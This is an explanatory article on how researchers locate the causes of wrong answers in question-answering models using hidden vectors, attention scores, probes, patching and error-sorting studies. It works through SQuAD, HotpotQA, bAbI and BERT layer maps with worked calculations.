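# Finding the causes of errors in question-answering models from hidden vectors and attention scores

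## Hidden vectors, attention scores and the possible causes of a wrong answer

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Nearly all such programs today are neural networks, which turn text into lists of numbers, pass the lists through a long series of learned calculations, and turn the result back into text. When an answer is wrong, researchers can examine the intermediate numbers to look for where the calculation went wrong. They mostly use hidden vectors and attention scores. A hidden vector is the list of numbers that the model holds for one small piece of text after one stage of processing. An attention score is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much information from one piece of text the model uses when it processes another.

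Finding the cause of a wrong answer is useful because different errors need different fixes. Some need more training data or a different network, while others need only a better prompt or a corrected answer key.

### Forms of question answering

In reading-comprehension question answering, a model receives a question and a passage. Many models answer by choosing a span, a run of words in the passage. The answers in SQuAD, a widely used collection of 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, are spans. One SQuAD question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" A sentence in the passage gives the answer, detention, so a model can find it mostly by matching words. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) compares this question with "What is Emily afraid of?" from bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning tasks. In the bAbI passage, one sentence says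 that Emily is a wolf and another says that wolves are afraid of cats, among several irrelevant sentences about sheep and mice. The answer, cats, requires both sentences, which are called the supporting facts.

In closed-book question answering, a model gets no passage and has to answer from what it learned in training. For example, it has to produce "Oasis" when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Multiple-choice questions list the right answer among wrong ones, which can make a large difference to how well the model does. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk). Almost all the models did worse in the reverse direction when they had to produce the answer,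 but none did noticeably worse when they only had to pick it from a list.

In free-text answering, the model's wording is unconstrained, so a test needs a way to decide whether "a Manchester group called Oasis" matches the reference answer "Oasis". Some tests require an exact string match, and others use a second language model to judge the answer.

### One question through a transformer

Almost every model discussed below is a transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A convenient example is the question "What is the capital of Poland?", which *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces through GPT-2 Medium, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt first showed the model one solved example, about France and Paris.

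The program begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). It looks up a starting vector for each token; in the original transformer each vector had 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each layer does the same thing to each token's vector:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

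The attention update brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward update works on each token separately. Every layer adds to each token's running vector, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this vector to an addressable memory that the parts of the network read from and write to.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The answer margin is the difference between the scores of two candidates. For example, if "Warsaw" scored 9 and "Krakow" 7, the margin would be 2 and "Warsaw" would be e², or about 7.4, times as probable. In BERT, the Google model that van Aken and colleagues studied, by contrast,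 each token's vector depends on the text to its right as well as to its left, and in span tasks the output layer scores each passage token as a possible start or end of the answer.

A researcher can apply the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the stack, a technique called the logit lens. With it, Merullo and colleagues found "Poland" as the top candidate at layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium and "Warsaw" by the end of layer 19, where a feed-forward update had made the switch. When the answer was already in the prompt, however, they could remove feed-forward updates in the later layers with comparatively little loss. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the lens fails to give plausible words in some models.

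### The attention formula, by hand

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's hidden vector: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they enter the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. In words: compare one token's query with every token's key, turn the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and take the weighted average of the values. Take three tokens, with numbers invented for the purpose and d = 4.

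| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Poland | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| ? | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The answer will come from the last token, the question mark. Multiplying its query by each key, number by number, and adding the products gives 2 for "capital", 4 for "Poland" and 0 for the question mark itself. Dividing these by √4 = 2 gives 1, 2 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives attention scores of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The head's output for the question mark is the average of the three values weighted by these scores, (1.07, 6.74), which comes mostly from the value of "Poland".

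The other two tokens work the same way with one restriction. In models that write from left to right, a token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the program sets every later comparison to minus infinity and softmax turns it into zero. All the scores together:

| Reading token | from capital | from Poland | from ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poland | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
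| ? | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Dividing by √d helps training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components give more extreme scores. With extreme scores, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the training signal becomes very small. Even in this toy case, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "Poland" from 0.67 to 0.87.

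A table like this is easy to read as an account of why the model answered as it did, a reading that researchers dispute.

### Knockout and patching

A knockout disables a head, a connection or a direction during a run to see whether the answer changes. For example, if the question mark can no longer draw on "Poland", its remaining comparisons are 1 and 0, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The output changes from (1.07, 6.74) to (3.19, 0.27), so the second number drops nearly to zero.

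In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention in real models given prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple". Blocking the last token's access to the subject ("Beats Music") over several neighbouring middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the other words at earlier layers cut the probability by 35–45%. From this and further experiments, they inferred that the models recall a fact in three steps. Early feed-forward updates add facts about the subject to the hidden vector of its last token, the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final token, and attention heads in higher layers extract the matching fact. They examined only questions that the models got right, so their results describe the normal route,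 with which failed runs can be compared.

Patching replaces a hidden vector during one run with a vector from another run. If the answer changes accordingly, the replaced vector carried information that affected the answer. Researchers can also patch a single update. Merullo and colleagues took the feed-forward update that had produced "Warsaw" and inserted it, across several layers, into runs on meaningless strings that contained the name of another country. On average, that country's capital rose from about tenth place among the candidates to third, and it reached first place in 21% of cases.

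### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden vectors. For error detection the property is whether the answer is wrong. The researcher runs the model on many questions, stores a hidden vector x for each, and marks each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe, of the kind that *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses, is logistic regression:

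P(wrong | x) = σ(x·w)

Here w is a list of trainable weights, the same length as x, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe must be tested on questions that were not used in training. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a very accurate probe establishes only a correlation between vectors and labels. The model may not use the information that the probe detects.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a probe that always outputs "right" is 80% accurate but detects no errors. One of van Aken and colleagues' probes had this problem in the first five layers, where it just predicted the more common label and still scored decently. The usual alternative is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one.

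Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 (again invented). Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes nine pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 outrank two each. The wrong answer therefore ranks higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, and halving every score wouldn't change it.

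### Four causes of a wrong answer

The word "cause" is hard to define for a system in which billions of numbers contribute to every output. A workable definition is that the cause of an error is what one would have to change to make the error go away.

| Cause | What has to change | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data problem | the training data | the model's design |
| Architecture problem | the model's design | training data that already suits the task |
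| Readout problem | the prompt, a threshold, or the decoding (the rule for picking tokens) | the trained model |
| Grading problem | the reference answer | the model and its answer |

Birthdays are the standard example of a data problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A model can't infer a birthday from patterns in other data, so the training text has to state it, preferably more than once. The paper proves that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first phase of training. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail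 Knowledge* (2022) reports a matching measurement, based on counts of the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Accuracy was correlated with this count and causally depended on it.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate errors caused by a model's architecture with the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should continue with "his mind", but the model's input is "out of" in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has. A window long enough to include the pronoun removes the error. BERT has a milder version of the same limit, since it accepts at most 512 tokens and cannot use a supporting fact that falls outside them.

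Some examples are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as chunks of several letters. Kalai and colleagues class this as a fault of the model because DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably. But R1 has the same network design as V3 and differs in its further training and written-out reasoning. By the definitions above, this is evidence against a pure architecture problem.

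Readout problems are common after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly after it. For 77.3% of them, the new answer was wrong only in format or wordiness. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300 without any change to the model. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying just the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of errors across 16 models. That evidence is a little weaker because the first token also makes the answer easier to guess.

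In a grading problem, the model's answer may have been correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, includes one on speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question asks what share of drafted tokens is accepted if both models are the same. The official answer was "less than 1", but Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the correct answer is exactly 1 when they checked the whole collection for *HLE-Verified*. On the questions where they corrected the wording or the reference answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that gain comes from corrections to the questions rather than to the reference answers.

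### What accuracy hides, and where size fits

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. An answer marked wrong scores zero whether the fact was missing from the training data or the answer key was incorrect. "I don't know" also scores zero, which, as Kalai and colleagues argue, rewards models for guessing.

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by missing facts from errors caused by a failure to access stored ones. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the source text that led up to it, and as known if the model correctly answers four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, yet without written-out reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Most of these models' errors therefore look like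 failures of access. Some of the gap must come from the stricter test for "known", which requires success on all four questions, while success on either of two tasks is enough for "encoded".

The causes of errors change with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) cut the share of facts that the model had not encoded from 85% to 23%, while a growing share of the remaining errors were failures to recall encoded facts. Since the number of parameters is part of a model's design, an error is an architecture problem if the training data already covers the fact well and only a larger model avoids the error. Training data usually doesn't cover rare facts that well. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated in 2022 that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well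 on questions with little support in the training data, so adding documents was the more plausible fix for those questions. Calderon and colleagues' newer figures are more encouraging. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages in their sample, though it could directly recall only 63% of those.

### Access to the internals

Calderon and colleagues worked from answers alone partly because the parameters of models such as GPT-5 are not public, and outsiders cannot read hidden vectors or cut connections without them. Most published work on internals therefore uses models whose parameters anyone can download, such as BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these are small or old by current standards, and results from one model family do not always hold in another. For example, Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward updates in GPT-2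 are mainly responsible for loading facts onto the subject, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models.

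## Error categories found by examining the answers

Researchers learn most from hidden vectors by comparing failed runs with successful ones, so they first need to know which answers are wrong and in what way. They can work out much of this from the questions and answers alone.

### Hand-sorted samples

The simplest method is to read a sample of wrong answers and assign each a likely cause. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2016) did this in *Question Answering over Knowledge Base with Neural Attention Combining Global Knowledge Information* for a model that answered questions using Freebase, a database of more than 3 billion facts. The model, which predates the transformer, computes attention weights over the words of the question, and these weights depend on the candidate answer. For the question "Who is the president of France?" and the candidate François Hollande, most of the weight should be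 on "president" and "France".

Out of 100 imperfectly answered questions, the researchers attributed 17 to wrong attention. In "What are the songs that Justin Bieber wrote?", for example, the weights for the answer type (a musical composition) were highest on "What" rather than "songs". Another 34 were complex questions. When asked when the Knicks last won the championship, for example, the model listed every championship they had won. Three were label errors, such as a reference answer that listed only Princeton for John Nash, who taught at both Princeton and MIT. The rest included questions where the system had picked the wrong main entity or returned too many answers.

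Zhang and colleagues blamed the wrong attention on biased training data and expected better data to fix it, but they didn't retrain the model to test this. They also didn't report how often the attention weights looked just as odd on questions that the model got right. The estimate of 17 in 100 is also imprecise, since a sample of that size is compatible with a true share from about 11% to 26%.

*Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg, 2018) compared four neural networks and a simpler baseline, all trained on SQuAD. The best network, DocQA, matched the reference answer exactly on 71.6% of the 10,570 test questions, but took its answer from the right sentence on 93.8%. The other three networks had a similar gap, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong words within the right sentence.

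The team then sorted 100 errors from each model. Some answers were a few words too long or too short. In others, the model confused two entities of the same type or missed a paraphrase. One model, asked to name a luxury division of Toyota, returned "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti", though only Lexus belongs to Toyota. Paraphrases were the most common problem for DrQA, a network whose inputs include a marker for passage words that also occur in the question. The marker may explain these errors, but confirming this would require testing a version of DrQA without it.

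All five models missed the same 13.7% of questions, which is nearly half of DocQA's errors. Because the models had the same training data, the questions that only some of them missed are more likely to reveal architecture problems. The shared errors could come from the data, from a limitation common to all five designs, or from the answer key.

In some datasets, the answer key accounted for many of the apparent errors. Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019), in *Bend but Don't Break?*, tested four models on four datasets and read 100 answers that had scored zero for each combination of model and dataset. On MS MARCO, which consists of real queries to the search engine Bing, 40% of the BERT answers they read were correct. A typical case is "5 years" as the usual length of a car loan, where the reference answer was "60-month". On HotpotQA, a dataset meant to test whether models can combine two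 passages, nearly 25% of the errors of BERT and another network, QANet, came from faulty questions or reference answers. A probe trained on labels like these would learn to flag many correct answers as errors.

### Testing a suspected difficulty on every question

In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) checked each suspected difficulty against successes as well as failures, because people who read only the errors can easily mistake a common feature of the dataset for a cause. For example, if a model fails on a passage full of technical terms, they may blame the terms even if the model does well on hundreds of other technical passages.

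They took the answers of three networks, each in a single and an ensemble version. A question was easy if all six outputs exactly matched a human answer (5,874 questions, or 56%) and hard if none overlapped with one (429, or 4%). For each suspected difficulty, they wrote a program to measure it and trained a logistic regression to use that measurement to identify the easy questions. They accepted the difficulty as an explanation if the AUROC reached 0.6, or if the measurement improved on the ones already accepted.

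| Measurement | AUROC for picking out easy questions |
|---|---|
| School grade level of the text | 0.53 |
| All readability measures together | 0.54 |
| Number of question words close to the answer | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer is a named entity, such as a date or person | 0.63 |
| Number of competing candidates in the passage | 0.65 |
| All word-matching and answer-type measures together | 0.71 |
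| The same, plus readability | 0.71 |

Readability made almost no difference, though a human reader would probably have blamed it for many errors. Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the networks behave roughly as if they work out what type of answer the question needs, find the spans of that type, and return the one with the most question words around it. For example, asked when the Super Bowl would go back to Roman numerals, all the systems chose June 4, 2014, the only date in the passage. The correct answer was "Super Bowl LI".

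An AUROC of 0.71 leaves much of the difficulty unexplained, and it is probably slightly too high because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same questions. Rondeau and Hazen doubted that the networks literally follow these steps. They suspected that the strategy works because SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and often reworded a sentence from it, but they couldn't test this.

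Pugaliya and colleagues ran similar regressions on HotpotQA. The total length of the passages had no significant effect, but the distance between the two supporting facts did. For three of the four models, every extra 100 tokens between the facts was associated with roughly half the odds of a correct answer.

### Queries and rewritten passages

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers in which researchers had sorted errors by hand. The samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total. The categories were also vague. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension models to reproduce a category called "imprecise answer boundaries" from the original paper on BiDAF, a 2016 network. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two tokens at either end, while another counted inexact answers with a word-overlap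 score above 0.7. The participants' versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, yet the participants rated the accuracy of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

Errudite is a tool that replaces such categories with exact queries over the whole dataset. Its main example is the distractor hypothesis, a version of which four of the ten participants had come up with independently. According to this hypothesis, BiDAF can tell that a question asks for, say, a person, but is often distracted by another person in the passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, for example, it answered John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. The query selects questions that meet four conditions:

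1. The reference answer is a named entity.
2. The passage contains other words of the same entity type.
3. BiDAF's answer is also of that type.
4. BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the reference answer.

Only 192 questions, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, met all four conditions. BiDAF was exactly right on 80% of questions with a named entity as the answer, and on 79% of those that also had a distractor in the passage. The hypothesis had seemed more important because distractors are easy to notice in a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that accuracy was 88% when BiDAF's answer had the right entity type. That figure is less informative because every correct answer has the right type, so the condition removes only wrong answers.

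Pugaliya and colleagues attribute about a third of the errors that BERT and QANet make on SQuAD to the same kind of confusion. That share isn't directly comparable with the 5.7%, because the models differ and because Pugaliya and colleagues looked only at completely wrong answers. The 5.7% is a share of all inexact answers, including those that were off by a word.

A query can show that distractors and errors occur together, but not that one causes the other. Errudite can therefore also rewrite the text and run the model again. In each of the 192 cases, Wu and colleagues replaced the distractor that BiDAF had chosen with the meaningless symbol "#":

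| BiDAF's new answer | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 91 | 48% |
| The same span, now containing "#" | 45 | 23% |
| A different wrong answer | 56 | 29% |

In the second group, something other than the distractor must have led the model to its answer, perhaps the surrounding words. In the third, the model almost always chose another distractor. The 91 corrected answers are about 2.7% of BiDAF's errors. Even these are not conclusive evidence of what caused the errors, because deleting the model's first choice leaves fewer candidates, which makes the right answer more likely whatever the cause. Some participants similarly worried about side effects of the edits.

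Rewriting can also expose faults outside the network. BiDAF seemed to get the year of John Mayow's death wrong because the tokenizer had treated "1641-1679" as a single token. A rule that added spaces around the dash corrected 4 of the 13 suspected cases it could edit, so tokenization was only part of the problem.

### Language models as sorters

Language models can now examine and categorize wrong answers. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each failed question along with the wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. They asked it to list the steps a correct solution needs, check each one, and label the first major error. The model then grouped the labels into categories. About 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets yielded 17 categories. The most common was faulty logical reasoning,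 followed by leaving out something the question required.

On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were mainly something other than reasoning errors, such as miscalculations or missing details. A low score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

To check the categories, the team had a second language model choose between the assigned label and a random alternative. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This is an easy test, since guessing would give 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. The sorter also only works on answers that show some working, and the first mistake in the written working may not be where the model's internal calculation went wrong.

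### Asking for the decisive facts separately

None of these methods can show whether a model lacked a fact or failed to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scientist QA, a dataset built to distinguish these cases. It pairs scientists who have very similar Wikipedia profiles and gives descriptions that fit both except for one detail. One question asks whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In two separate conversations, the model must also say whether Einstein received that prize and whether Witten did.

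Hu and colleagues asked four models 2,925 such questions without web access, running each model at a lower and a higher level of reasoning. The last three columns sort the wrong answers by how the model did on the two yes/no questions.

| Model and reasoning level | Wrong answers | Both facts right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 699 | 424 | 266 | 9 |
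| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 182 | 66 | 107 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1,089 | 600 | 468 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoner | 309 | 140 | 152 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 73 | 57 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 92 | 74 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 344 | 198 | 134 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 300 | 159 | 133 | 8 |

At the low setting, Claude had both facts right in 60.66% of its errors. Across all the models and settings, the share of errors with neither fact right was highest for DeepSeek's reasoner, at 5.50%. Complete ignorance could also explain some of the errors in the "one right" column. The correct replies to the two yes/no questions are always opposite, so a model that knew nothing and said "no" to both would get exactly one right. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they take 5.50% as the most that complete ignorance can explain.

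The "both right" column is better evidence. A model that guessed would get both facts wrong about as often as it got both right, but Claude at the low setting got both wrong in 9 errors and both right in 424. Luck can explain few of those 424 errors. They look like readout problems, since the model gives every fact it needs for the right answer when asked in two simpler prompts. More reasoning also helped Claude a great deal, but it made Gemini slightly worse. Gemini's low error counts are hard to compare with the others because Gemini also wrote the questions.

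When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors at the low setting fell from 699 to 5, and six of the eight settings had none. So the models can compare two descriptions in the prompt, but have trouble retrieving and comparing the same facts from memory. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that a strong association from training, such as between a scientist and a particular award or university, overrides the decisive detail. They couldn't check this because the training data is not public, and they describe their results as "behavioral rather than mechanistic".

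Researchers can also sort errors by resampling, which means asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answer changes. But even detailed sorting doesn't show where in the model an error occurred. Suppose a model answers "Albert Einstein" to the question above. In terms of the three steps that Geva and colleagues described, three different failures could produce this answer: the early layers may not have added the Nobel Prize to Einstein's hidden vector, the attention heads may not have carried it to the final token, or it may have reached the final token but been outweighed by a stronger association.

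## Mapping hidden vectors layer by layer

Researchers can compare the hidden vectors after every layer to find where a run went wrong. Van Aken and colleagues did this for BERT in 2019, partly to learn how and why the model gives wrong answers. BERT is tiny by current standards, so their study is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good introduction to the approach and its weaknesses.

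### Making the maps

They fine-tuned a 12-layer version of BERT on SQuAD and bAbI and a 24-layer version on HotpotQA. The analysis then had four steps:

1. They drew right and wrong answers at random from the test questions and stored the vector of every token after every layer. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger one.
2. They reduced each vector to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA) and plotted the tokens as points. PCA finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and keeps only each point's position along these two.
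3. They checked the clusters they saw with k-means. This method divides points into k groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
4. They trained probes on every layer for five sub-tasks: naming the type of an entity, deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing, naming the relation between two entities, classifying the question, and deciding whether a sentence is a supporting fact.

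Only the distances between tokens on such a map matter, because a token's position has no meaning in itself. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), a web tool that draws these maps, fits PCA separately for each question and layer. A token may therefore move from left to right between two layers just because the axes have changed.

### Four phases

The maps seemed to show BERT going through four phases. For the question "What is Emily afraid of?", they look like this:

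- **Topical clusters.** In the early layers, words with similar meanings lie together, whatever the question is.
- **Linked entities.** In the middle layers, "Emily" lies close to "wolf" and "wolves", which the passage connects with her.
- **Question matched to supporting fact.** Later, the tokens of the question lie among those of "Wolves are afraid of cats".
- **Answer separated.** In the last layers, "cats" lies apart from all the other tokens.

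The probes partly confirm this order. They could detect entity types first, but detected mentions and relations best in later layers. On SQuAD and bAbI, the probe for supporting facts kept improving towards the top of the network. But the phases overlap, and some maps showed the question next to its supporting fact much earlier.

HotpotQA was an exception that may explain some errors. The probe for supporting facts did poorly on this dataset, and hardly better on the fine-tuned model than on BERT without fine-tuning. Van Aken and colleagues concluded that BERT did badly on HotpotQA because it couldn't identify the right facts. BERT's scores support this conclusion, rising from 56.8 when the passage included distracting sentences to 80.4 when it contained only the supporting facts. But a shorter passage also has fewer wrong spans to choose from, so better matching of the question to the facts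 may not account for the whole gain.

### Two patterns in wrong answers

In some failed runs, all four phases appear but centre on the wrong fact. In one SQuAD example, the question's tokens lie next to a sentence that doesn't answer the question. BERT takes its wrong answer, "lectures", from that sentence, and the real supporting fact doesn't stand out on the map. According to *VisBERT*, this pattern is common when the wrong answer is of the right type, and it is visible well before the last layer.

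In other failed runs, the phases never develop. Most tokens stay in a single cluster or remain in the topical clusters of the early layers almost to the end. This tends to happen when the model has low confidence and its answer is far from the correct one.

These patterns could help a researcher decide what to test next. For example, if the question lies next to the wrong sentence, they could delete that sentence and run the model again, much as Wu and colleagues did with distractors. But neither pattern shows whether the data or the architecture caused the error. BERT might match the wrong sentence because it saw too few similar questions in training, or because its design makes the right match hard to learn. The researchers also didn't count how many errors followed each pattern, or how many correct answers had equally blurry maps.

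### BERT and GPT-2 on the same questions

Van Aken and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the same datasets:

| Dataset | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA with distractors | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| bAbI | 93.4 | 99.9 |

GPT-2 did worse than BERT on every dataset except bAbI, where it made almost no errors. Most of BERT's bAbI errors came from two of the 20 tasks: task 17, on the relative positions of objects, and task 19, on finding a route. If all the tasks count equally, BERT must have failed at least a third of the questions in those two, on average. The researchers took the gap between the models on bAbI as a sign that GPT-2 is better at positional and geometric reasoning.

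The comparison can't show that BERT's architecture caused the gap on bAbI. The two models differ in design, since only BERT's tokens can draw on text to their right. But they also learned from different text (books and Wikipedia for BERT, web pages for GPT-2) and on different tasks (filling in missing words for BERT, predicting the next word for GPT-2). Any of these differences could have produced the gap. Isolating the effect of the design would require training both networks on the same data.

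GPT-2's map for the Emily question was also less clear. The question and the supporting fact stood apart from the other sentences, but so did the irrelevant sentence "Sheep are afraid of wolves", and the answer, "cats", stayed with the rest of its sentence. GPT-2 still solved bAbI almost perfectly, so a model doesn't seem to need a clear fourth phase to answer correctly.

### From pictures to a measurement

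Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, turned one feature of the maps into a number. They had noticed that the tokens of the answer lie close together when the model is right, and mix with the rest of the passage when it is wrong. To measure this, they used the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

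Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers first used PCA to remove noise, keeping more than two dimensions so as to preserve 95% of the variance. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs of answer tokens. For example, a three-token answer whose pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.7.

The model was DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD or on SubjQA, a set of questions about customer reviews. The table gives the average similarity for correctly answered test questions minus the average for wrongly answered ones.

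| Layer | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.031 | −0.034 |
| 2 | +0.021 | −0.031 |
| 3 | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| 4 | +0.023 | +0.109 |
| 5 | +0.094 | +0.133 |
| 6 | +0.095 | +0.129 |

The gap is clear from layer 4 on SubjQA and from layer 5 on SQuAD. Muttenthaler and colleagues went too far in inferring that errors start at layer 4, because an earlier layer could have introduced a fault that only later affected the similarity.

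The averages also hide a lot of overlap between correct and wrong answers. In his thesis, *Subjective Question Answering*, Muttenthaler (2020) reports that similarity at layer 5 exceeded 0.5 for about 64% of correct SubjQA answers and about 29% of wrong ones. If half of all answers were correct, a similarity above 0.5 would raise the chance that an answer is correct only from 50% to 69%. He does not explain the tightly clustered wrong answers. They might be cases like "lectures", where the usual phases centre on the wrong fact.

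The team then trained a small network to predict from the similarities whether an answer was right. They compared it with simple heuristics, mainly the answer's length and its word overlap with the question. The scores are macro F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one.

| Predictor | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 45.65% | 42.11% |
| Answer-token similarity | 49.19% | 69.36% |
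| Heuristics | 87.23% | 61.90% |
| Best combination of the two | 88.43% | 76.42% |

On SubjQA, similarity was the better predictor and added a lot to the heuristics. On SQuAD, it was nearly useless alone and added about one point to the heuristics. The measure also doesn't work for one-token answers, because they have no pairs of tokens to compare.

A more basic problem is that the researchers present the method as needing no labelled data, but they trained the small network on 700 labelled answers from SQuAD and 475 from SubjQA. They also seem to have measured the tokens of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. For example, for one question the model got wrong, about the term Eisenhower used for the character of communism, the answer listed with its similarities is "atheistic", which is correct. If they did this throughout, nobody could use the measure without already knowing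 the right answers. The results would still be evidence that the model processes the right answer differently when it fails to choose it.

### How a map can mislead

Van Aken and colleagues tried three projection methods and chose PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters. They then ran k-means with k set to the number of clusters visible on the PCA map. The agreement between k-means and the map only weakly confirms the clusters, because k-means always returns k groups, even when the data has no natural ones. A stricter check would have fixed k in advance or compared the result with shuffled data.

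Reducing 768 numbers to two also loses information. Two tokens that differ only in directions that PCA drops will land on the same spot, even if they are far apart in the full space. The loss is probably worse in the early layers, because *Transformer Dynamics* found that they spread their variance over more dimensions than later ones. So a map might look disorganized in the first layers and orderly in the last partly because two dimensions describe the last layers better.

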